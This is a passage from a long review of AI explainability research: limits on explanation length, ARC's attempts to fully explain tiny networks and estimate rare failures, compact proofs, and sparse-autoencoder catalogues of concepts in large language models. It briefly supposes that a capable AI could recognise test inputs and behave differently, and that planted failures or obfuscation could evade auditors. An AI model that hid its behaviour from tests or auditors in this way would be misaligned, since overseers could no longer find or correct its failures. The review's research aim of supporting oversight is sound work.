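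Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection. They prove that the average complexity of correct outputs can exceed their entropy, the part due to chance, by any amount. Their example is a task with a single correct answer that has no short description. There is no chance involved, so a perfect system has a log perplexity of zero and its explanation has to contain the whole answer. This shows that the theorem has consequences for some tasks, but not that ordinary tasks are among them. In fact, if a program can compute the true probabilities of the correct outputs, the theorem never demands an explanation much longer than that program. (This follows from the same proof, with the true probabilities in place of the AI system's.)

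Writing English is presumably partly like reciting the directory and partly like flipping coins, and nobody can calculate the proportions. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that the complexity is real, based on the fact that programmers never got good general text out of short programs and succeeded only with large language models. The hypothesis seems reasonable, but the historical record would look the same if a short program existed and nobody had found it yet.

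A complicated environment doesn't always require a complicated system. Suzuki and Wang take a simple rule for generating outputs and shift a tiny amount of probability to one output that has no short description. The new rule is at least about as complex as that output, because anyone who had the rule could find the output by looking for the change. Yet a system that follows the old rule still performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation. They therefore measure the complexity of individual outputs rather than the complexity of the rule that generates them.

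The constant c may weaken the theorem the most. If an explanation is in English, the interpretation function has to interpret English, and a program that does this well would probably be a large language model, billions of bits long. In the proof, c falls by at least three bits for each bit of the interpretation function. For outputs of ordinary length, the right-hand side of the inequality would then be far below zero, so it would set no lower limit. The theorem is therefore most informative about readers who know little in advance.

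### The weights as a complete explanation

An upper limit on the length is much easier to find. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, and together with a fixed program to run them, they determine everything the network does. Suzuki and Wang point out that a published model's code and weights already count as a completely faithful explanation of it.

AI models have too many weights for anyone to read. A model with a billion weights, small by 2026 standards, has 16 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, covers about 4 billion bits a year, so reading this model would take four years. A model with a trillion weights would take about 2,000 years, even at 8 bits per weight. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, which is only about 233,000 bits.

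The shortest completely faithful explanation of a system can never be longer than the system's own description plus a constant, so the information requirement, measured by description length, cannot outgrow the system. If a developer makes a model ten times larger, the explanation grows at most about tenfold, and by less if the new weights are partly redundant. The obstacle is still human reading speed, which does not increase as models grow.

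The computation needed to draw conclusions from a description can outgrow the description itself. For example, a program might multiply two whole numbers, both greater than 1, and raise an alarm if the product equals one particular 617-digit number. The program fits on a page and is easy to understand. But if the 617-digit number is the product of two large primes, finding the inputs that raise the alarm means finding those primes, and no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. An overseer with a complete explanation of the program would still be unable to work out which inputs raise the alarm. Doubling the number of digits adds less than a page to the program but makes the search enormously longer.

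*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) makes much the same point as Park's essay on irreducibility, using an example from physics. Newton's equations for three bodies that attract one another are short and well understood, but no general formula gives the bodies' later positions, so physicists have to approximate the motion numerically.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not its running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their result. They note that language models and image generators reuse the same weights many times, so these systems do even more computation than their weights suggest. A theorem about the time needed to draw conclusions from an explanation would be more relevant to auditing than one about the explanation's length, but it would also be much harder to prove.

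The weights also don't show where the model's behaviour came from. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining the course of a river without mentioning the valley. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has copied a book or learned from mislabelled images needs the data as well. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the roughly 245 billion words used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

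### Simpler explanations and exponential growth

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. If the Kolmogorov complexity of g (the length of the shortest program that computes it) is much lower than that of f, the two must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. The shortest perfect explanation therefore needs exactly as many bits as the shortest program for the system.

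This is true but weaker than it may sound, because the theorem guarantees only a single disagreement. If the 30-setting program fails in just one configuration, which follows no pattern, the explanation "it never fails" is wrong only once and is about 30 bits shorter than a complete one, because it doesn't name that configuration. The simpler explanation is excellent if no customer ever uses the configuration. If somebody planted the failure, though, the 30 missing bits are the only ones that matter, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two cases.

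Rao also reports that an explanation's complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This seems to contradict the upper limit set by the weights, because adding an input to a network usually adds only a modest number of weights.

The result concerns Lipschitz functions, whose outputs differ by at most K·r when their inputs are a distance r apart, for some fixed number K. To explain such a function to within a given error, Rao divides the space of inputs into small cubes and records the function's value at the centre of each. With K = 1, variables between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of 0.1, a function of one variable needs 5 cubes and a function of two variables needs 64. Ten variables require about 1.1 trillion cubes, and a hundred variables require a number of cubes with 170 digits.

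This calculation shows that such a table is enough, but not that it is necessary. The average of a hundred inputs is a Lipschitz function, for example, and the words "take the average" explain it perfectly. An explainer can also use a network's weights instead of the table, since both describe the same function, and for any network that fits on a computer, the weights are far shorter than a table with a 170-digit number of entries.

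Some Lipschitz functions need an exponentially long explanation. Dividing the ten-input space into 4^10 = 1,048,576 cubes and putting a bump of height 0.125 in each, pointing either up or down, gives 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and most of these explanations must have about a million bits. With a hundred inputs, the figure rises to 4^100 bits, a 61-digit number. However, any network that reproduced such a function to within 0.1 would need just as many bits of weights. The explanation grows exponentially only if the system does too, so the two results agree.

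Rao offers a separate lower limit as confirmation that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but the formula doesn't support this. In the formula, an explanation's error shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k/d), where k is the explanation's complexity and d is the number of inputs. For a given error, the minimum k therefore grows in proportion to d, not exponentially. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the minimum is about 33 bits if the constant factor is 1.

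Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. This is a good objection to a law that requires a short explanation of everything a powerful system does, but not to one that requires a correct answer to a specific question. Rao's analysis also supports narrower requirements, because an explanation that has to be accurate only in one region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole system.

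### Explanations of a fixed size

In most real uses, the explanation stays the same size while the model grows. Sarkar argues that this makes explainability a race against complexity. Earlier experiments found that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can contain. If its form stays the same, an explanation has to leave out more detail as models grow.

A page of 3,000 characters holds at most 21,000 bits. A one-page explanation of a model with a billion 16-bit weights therefore compresses the weights by a factor of about 760,000. For a model with a trillion such weights, the factor is about 760 million.

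The arithmetic is right, but the number of weights overstates how much information an explanation could lose. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. What an explanation loses also may not matter for the question being asked. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee who says that the bus was cancelled has explained being late, although this leaves out nearly everything that happened in the employee's brain. Sarkar concludes that explainability may never catch up with model complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems, partly because people use much of their technology for low-stakes work.

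Describing repeated parts only once also shortens an explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring explanations by their compositional description length. They represent a model as a diagram of parts and add up the lengths of three descriptions: how the parts are connected, what each distinct part does, and how the parts relate to concepts that people understand. If a part appears in many places, its function is described once, and each further appearance adds only the length of describing its connections.

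Suppose a model uses the same 10,000-bit part in 100 places, and it takes 50 bits to describe how the part is connected in each place. Describing every copy separately would take over a million bits. Describing the part once takes 10,000 bits, plus 5,000 for the connections. If the model doubles in size by using the part in another 100 places, the description grows by only a third, from 15,000 bits to 20,000, so in this case the information needed grows more slowly than the model.

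A compositional description does not get around the Kolmogorov limits, since the shortest program for a system already exploits every repetition. Its advantage is practical. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but researchers can try to reduce a compositional description length step by step, by splitting a complicated part into simpler ones that together do the same thing. Gauderis and colleagues show that a split is worthwhile only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the model as it adds in making sense of the new parts. This condition is needed because compression alone can produce parts that are short to write down but impossible to understand.

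They hope this will be rare, because a model that performs well probably relies on regularities that people can grasp too. They call this a conjecture, and their formal results don't depend on it. They also cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small pieces. But the same is true of a computer chip with billions of logic gates, and a list of the gates would explain very little to most people. Whether trained networks contain many reusable parts is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it by fully explaining very small networks and cataloguing some of the concepts in large ones.

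Suzuki and Wang argue from their theorem that people will have to give up complete faithfulness in most applications, because they can't make the task simpler and won't accept poor performance or unreadable explanations. They advise researchers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its application, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. A complete explanation that people can read may still be possible where a simpler, less accurate model is good enough.

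The advice is sound even if the theorem turns out to set only a low minimum length for explanations of real systems, because the length of the weights is enough to justify it. A bank that wants to know whether its credit model takes an applicant's postcode into account needs a yes or a no. The length of that answer doesn't depend on the size of the model, though the work of finding it may well. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only complete explanations, and they leave limits on partial ones to future research. Somebody also has to decide which parts of the behaviour matter, often without knowing what the other parts are.

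## Explaining very small networks completely

Anyone can read all the weights of a very small network in a few minutes, so reading speed is no obstacle to explaining one. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (here, weights), each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put a lot of work into one with 432 but failed to explain it fully. They argue that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

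### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that locate the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 7, 1, the right answer is position 3. The network reads the numbers one at a time and stores a few running values in units called neurons. At each step, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values, and replaces a negative result with zero. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The network is called recurrent because it reuses the same weights at every step.

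A network with d neurons that processes lists of n numbers has d weights for taking in the numbers one at a time, d² for updating the neurons and nd for the scores. That makes 10 weights for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC found weights by hand that solve this perfectly. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second number, the first neuron holds 5 − 3 = 2, and the second holds 0 because 3 − 5 is negative. The score for position 1 is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the score for position 2 is −2. The network therefore picks position 1, where the 3 is.

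The trained network is messier and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong when the numbers are drawn from a standard bell curve. ARC proved that the difference between its two scores always has the form ax − by, where x and y are the two inputs and a and b are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the answer is always right because the correct one of a and b is larger. In the other two, a and b have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), very close to the measured rate.

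### Estimating the loss without sampling

This calculation is an example of what ARC means by an explanation. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by deduction from the network's structure. This "mechanistic estimate" must be at least as accurate, in mean squared error, as an estimate made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's worked examples use accuracy, which is closely related to loss. The explanation of the 10-parameter network easily meets this standard, because it replaces tens of thousands of random samples with a handful of operations.

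Sampling is hard to improve on for larger networks. The 432-parameter network is right on 95.3% of lists, and testing it on 10,000 random lists typically estimates this to within about 0.2 percentage points. The test takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, so measuring this network's accuracy doesn't require an explanation of how it works.

ARC wants explanations because sampling is impractical for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an AI output that is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to observe one, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. Butler and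 Finelli objected to multiplying failure rates in this way because engineers had only assumed independence, so ARC's estimate is justified only if independence is derived from the network. ARC also worries that a highly intelligent system may recognise inputs designed to tempt it into misbehaving.

The test also catches explanations that merely sound right. A researcher can describe a few neurons persuasively and still be unable to calculate how often the network fails.

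The deductive part of the test is strict. Suppose an analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but someone checks 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimate should rise only to 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the analysis connects the checked inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of why to exist, and the estimate can change once someone supplies it.

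ARC has a harder test, called surprise accounting, of whether it fully understands a network. The surprise of a fact, in bits, measures how unlikely it would be by chance, so a check that would pass half the time by chance has one bit of surprise. The test adds up the surprise of everything the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. A larger total suggests that the explanation treats facts as separate coincidences when training gave them a common cause.

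For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four, which takes 14 bits. Checking which of a and b is larger in four regions takes 4 bits, and checking that they are nearly equal in the other two takes 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimization in training, but it did not measure that optimization independently, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement.

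### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is the most information that training could have put there. Checking every region would also eventually take more compute than sampling.

The 32-parameter network, which handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, is already deep enough for this to matter. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, so that one calculation could cover several similar cases. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. ARC learned enough to build an improved version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

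Even at 32 bits per weight, the 432-parameter network takes up only 13,824 bits, which fits on one page. That page is a completely faithful explanation by the definition used in the theorem on explanation length, but it is difficult to deduce anything from it.

ARC made some progress by looking for neurons that depend on few others. One neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the newest, and another holds the amount by which the newest number raises that maximum. Three more each hold a maximum minus the newest number. One of these maxima covers the whole list so far, while the other two each leave out one recent number. Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum falls only if that number was the largest, and it then falls to the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, 1, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out any other number keeps it at 9.

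ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that has 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. This shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to those in its own design. Most of the 11 neurons it hadn't explained are densely connected to others, and the errors from treating weights as exactly 0 or 1 grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC has no method for estimating the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and has challenged other researchers to find one.

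### Two readers' interpretations

Two readers of *AlgZoo* attempted the challenge and posted their findings in the comments. One studied four neurons and found that a simple formula fits their combined effect on the next step. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. It accounts for 99.2% of the variation, or about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader described the analysis as far from complete by ARC's standards, since it left out most of the other neurons and did not explain how the network tracks positions.

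The other reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy. In his account, the neurons' values trace out a spiral over time, and the angle around it encodes a position in the list. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deriving the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons stay above zero at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so he could combine all the steps into a single matrix. He found that three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when the largest number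 comes second.

Neither reader produced an accuracy estimate, so neither passed the test. One of Keane's results suggests why getting from a good description to a good estimate is hard. When he set every number in each list except the two largest to zero, the network made no mistakes. Its errors on ordinary lists must therefore involve the eight smaller numbers. A perfect account of the simplified case would put the accuracy at 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Testing the network on just 20 random lists would typically give an estimate about as far off.

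### Objections to the test

The comparison with sampling is least informative for the rare events that motivate it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction to the idea for non-mathematicians, points out that guessing zero for a very rare event already gives a tiny squared error. If an event has a probability of one in a million, guessing zero has a squared error of 10^−12, while sampling 10,000 inputs has a mean squared error of about 10^−10, a hundred times larger. An estimator could therefore beat sampling without any information about the network. Relative error is a better measure because a guess of zero always has a relative error of 100%.

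An explanation could also support an accurate estimate just by including the answer. ARC deals with this by requiring the same explanation to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

A researcher at ARC acknowledges in a personal account of its work that nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". He also discusses obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that someone reading its code learns nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe that this is possible for any program, including a neural network. ARC plans to get around it by watching the network during training and noting new structure as it forms. An auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

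Another objection is that the test is too demanding for most audits. An auditor may be able to find out whether a network ever uses the third number in a list without estimating the network's average loss. A good estimate of the average loss might not answer that question.

### Compact proofs

An older approach gives a guarantee instead of an estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network used in large language models. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of several whole numbers, and tried 102 proof strategies. Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a computation, and its length is the amount of computation needed to check it.

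The longest kind of proof consists of running the network on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes 64^4 = 16,777,216 runs. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of the network. These transformers attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can cover a whole group of lists at once by checking the worst case.

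Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, because they applied a single worst case to many lists, most of which were not that bad. At a given length, proofs based on a more faithful account of the network gave tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using a proof's length and the tightness of its bound to measure how well somebody understands a network.

The shortest proofs were weak because the weights contained unstructured noise. Training leaves many small deviations from the tidy algorithm, with no pattern that a proof could use to summarise them. Calculating their combined effect would make the proof too long, so a short proof's bound has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. For example, 32 independent deviations of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.6, but the worst case is 3.2. When several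 successive matrices contain such noise, these worst-case estimates compound.

Later work extended the approach to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock. They found that one layer approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron, and used this to bound the layer's behaviour with computation proportional to its number of weights. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, about three times as fast as checking every input. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, which suggests that published explanations can be less complete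 than they look.

ARC's estimates avoid the worst-case assumption because they can treat noise as random and let it cancel out. But unlike a correct proof, an estimate can be wrong.

### Results on untrained networks

Letting noise cancel out works best when all of a network's weights are random, as they are before training. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for such networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, passes its input through a series of layers, using each one once. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how its mean, variance and higher-order correlations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input.

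A single neuron shows the advantage of calculating the average output over estimating it from samples. If the neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and it replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. With many layers the formulas become approximations, which the method improves by tracking more correlations.

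For networks with four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, the best versions of ARC's method were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though ARC's code often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. The method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with a relative error below 30%.

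These random networks have 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the trained network that ARC can't explain. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the smaller network is also recurrent, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to explain even when their weights are random. Still, it shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to explain. Training creates specific high-order correlations that the method doesn't track. ARC hopes to supply the method with advice about which correlations matter, updated at each step of training.

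ARC's methods also break down as random networks get deeper. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve them, with a $100,000 prize pool. The final phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

The contest allows any method, including running the network. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a first-phase entry that scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference. The entry relies on the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network. Beating random sampling is therefore not enough to show that anybody understands a network, so ARC's additional requirement that estimates be mechanistic matters a great deal.

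Progress on trained networks has been slower. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk, ARC researcher Hilton (2026) still said that matching sampling can be "surprisingly difficult". According to the personal account from ARC, its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

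### What the small networks show about growth

Large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so ARC regards fully understanding AlgZoo's networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. A model with a billion weights has over two million times as many as the network ARC failed to explain fully. ARC's failure on such a small network is strong evidence that present methods can't explain a large model completely.

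ARC's work is much weaker evidence about how fast the difficulty grows. ARC describes one success, one probable success and one failure, which are too few to fit a curve with any confidence. Between the networks with 32 and 432 parameters, the number of neurons quadrupled and the lists became more than three times as long, so it isn't clear which change caused the failure. The exponential growth that ARC describes comes from checking every region, and a better method might avoid it. To establish how difficulty grows with size, researchers would have to explain many networks of intermediate sizes, on several tasks, and measure how much work each explanation took.

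ARC conjectures that the growth is modest. Its matching sampling principle holds that every network has an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the network's number of parameters, and that a suitable estimator can use this explanation to perform as well as sampling. A stronger version adds that an algorithm could find the explanation during training, in time at most proportional to the training time. If the stronger version is true, the information needed for this kind of claim grows no faster than the network, and an overseer with computing power comparable to the developer's could keep pace.

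However, ARC expects that such explanations may be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people, so it wants an algorithm to read them instead of a human overseer. The conjecture is unproven, and no one has yet explained even a 432-parameter network, which fits on a page, in this way.

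## Cataloguing the concepts inside large language models

Most interpretability research on large language models is less ambitious than ARC's. Researchers try to list the concepts a model represents and see which are active when it produces a given output, but they don't claim to account for everything the model does. A good enough catalogue could let an overseer look up one worrying concept and ignore the rest.

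In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Whether it does depends partly on how many concepts a model holds and what resources it takes to find them, and several research groups have published figures on both.

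### More features than neurons

The concepts inside a large language model are hard to catalogue because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature spread over many neurons. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept.

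Two neurons can store three features. Suppose feature A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows equally spaced around a circle. To measure how active a feature is, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only A is active, the neurons hold (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero correctly leaves only A.

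If A and B are active together, both readings drop to 0.5. If all three are active, the patterns cancel, leaving the neurons at zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, which is normal for concepts because hardly any are relevant to a given sentence. Large networks can also represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A model's neuron count is therefore a poor guide to how long the catalogue has to be.

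### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal activity as a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Researchers ran the model on ordinary text and recorded its activity at one point as a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder scores how well each dictionary entry matches the list, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies the pattern of each of those k entries by its score and adds the results to rebuild the list. If x is the original list and b is a constant offset, the remaining scores are z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and the rebuilt list is x̂ = W_dec z + b. Training adjusts both sets of weights, W_enc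 and W_dec, to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

The autoencoder learns its entries without a preset list of concepts. People then read the passages that activate an entry and try to name what those passages have in common. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), one entry responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others respond to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as rings in algebra.

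Large dictionaries tend to fill up with dead entries, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead entries without precautions, and only 7% in their largest dictionary with them. They count an entry as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. This rule is sensible for saving computing power, but an entry for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would normally count as dead too, even though an overseer might care about that concept.

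### What GPT-4's dictionary missed

To measure how much the dictionary captured, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at that point with the dictionary's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with removing the activity entirely. Removing the activity damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

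OpenAI estimated that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might need "billions or trillions of features". It also acknowledged that many of the 16 million entries in its dictionary had no clear pattern, that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right, and that the dictionary covered only one point in the model.

The study also measured how the error falls as the autoencoder gets more computing power. An error of 1 is what someone would get by always guessing the average activity, and 0 is a perfect reconstruction. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

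error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is the computing power for training the autoencoder, as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took. The 0.09 is a floor that more computing power doesn't lower. Halving the remainder means multiplying C by 2^(1/0.084), which is about 3,800.

| Computing power, relative to GPT-4's pretraining | Reducible error | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0.147 | 0.237 |
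| 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.164 |
| 147 | 0.037 | 0.127 |

Starting from a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, one halving requires about 4% of GPT-4's total, and a second requires 147 times that total. The last row extrapolates far beyond anything in the study, and the formula describes one training method on one model. Still, an overseer who needed this much computing power for a complete catalogue would not keep pace.

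A slightly better exponent would greatly reduce the computing power needed. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar study of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole documents. Its exponents run from −0.11 to −0.16, and its formula has no floor below which the error cannot fall, so halving the error would take between about 76 and 545 times the computing power. Embeddings may well be easier to break down than the activity in the middle of GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's method was inefficient.

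Gao and colleagues fitted another formula, which relates error to the size of the dictionary. With 32 active entries per token, it implies that halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many entries. If the trend continued, a dictionary of 16 million entries would have to grow to over a billion, consistent with OpenAI's estimate. But at 32 active entries the error has a floor of about 0.20, so even an unlimited dictionary would miss a fifth of the variation in the model's activity. Some of that remainder could be noise, or structure that doesn't fit the dictionary format.

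The computation needed for training also grows faster than the dictionary. Training GPT-4 autoencoders with n entries until they stopped improving took an amount of text roughly proportional to n^0.65. Since the computation for each token also rises with n, doubling the dictionary roughly triples the total. Gao and colleagues expect the n^0.65 relationship to break down eventually, because each entry would otherwise have less and less text to learn from.

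### How the dictionary grows with the model

OpenAI's study also provides evidence on whether the gap widens. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models with the same design as GPT-4, the smallest of which used about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. With the number of active dictionary entries fixed at 32, autoencoders for larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

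Because the error falls more slowly for large models, the gap between the number of entries that small and large models need widens as the overseer requires more accuracy. For example, if the exponent were −0.20 for a small model and −0.16 for a large one, halving the reducible error would take 32 times as many entries for the small model and 76 times as many for the large one. Halving it twice would take 1,024 and about 5,800 times as many.

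This supports only the direction of the warning from Barez and colleagues. Gao and colleagues don't state how many more entries a model ten times the size needs, so their result is compatible with a dictionary that grows more slowly than the model. Keeping 32 active entries may also have put the larger models at a disadvantage, since they could be using more concepts at once.

Google DeepMind has since built dictionaries for a whole family of open models, Gemma 3, in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists two versions each of five model sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters), which add up to about 88.5 billion parameters. The tools therefore have at least 11 times as many parameters as the models they describe, or at least 22 times if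 each size is counted once.

This ratio overstates what a single audit needs, because much of the trillion parameters is in alternative versions of the same tools, which researchers can choose between. The release includes four versions of each tool for every layer, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, and more versions for selected layers. For finding features related to some behaviour, the announcement recommends dictionaries with about 262,000 entries from a few of the layers.

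The ratio also doesn't count the computing power, the 110 petabytes (over 600,000 times the size of the ten models at 16 bits per parameter), or the time people spend finding out what the entries mean. It doesn't indicate how much of each model's behaviour the tools capture.

The earlier Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, took about 20 pebibytes of storage and hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Storage rose about fivefold between the releases, but the increase can't be attributed to model size alone, because the newer release also covers more models and more places inside each.

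Gemma Scope 2 uses the same standard dictionary sizes for small and large models. A typical transformer layer that handles lists of d numbers has about 12d² weights, and a dictionary with n entries has about 2dn weights. A dictionary with 262,144 entries is therefore about 44 times the size of the layer if d is 1,000, but only about 9 times if d is 5,000. The number of entries could grow in proportion to d without making the dictionary larger relative to the layer. Somebody would have to measure whether that is enough to keep the error constant.

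### Entries that crowd onto one feature

So far, a larger dictionary has meant a longer list of concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) describe how this might not hold if some features are curved structures rather than single directions. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a circle, with midnight between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m.

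Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. With 24 entries instead of four, each entry covered a smaller arc and the reconstruction was slightly better. The reconstruction could keep improving until there were dozens of entries, although the circle was only one feature. If a curved feature is common enough, refining it can reduce the error more than finding a new but rare concept would.

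Whether this becomes a serious problem depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a curved feature falls in proportion to n^−β when n dictionary entries share it. The number of features found then rises in proportion to the total number of entries, N, if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features.

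A simulation gave a more extreme result. One very common feature was curved and all the others were simple. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million entries all represented the curved one.

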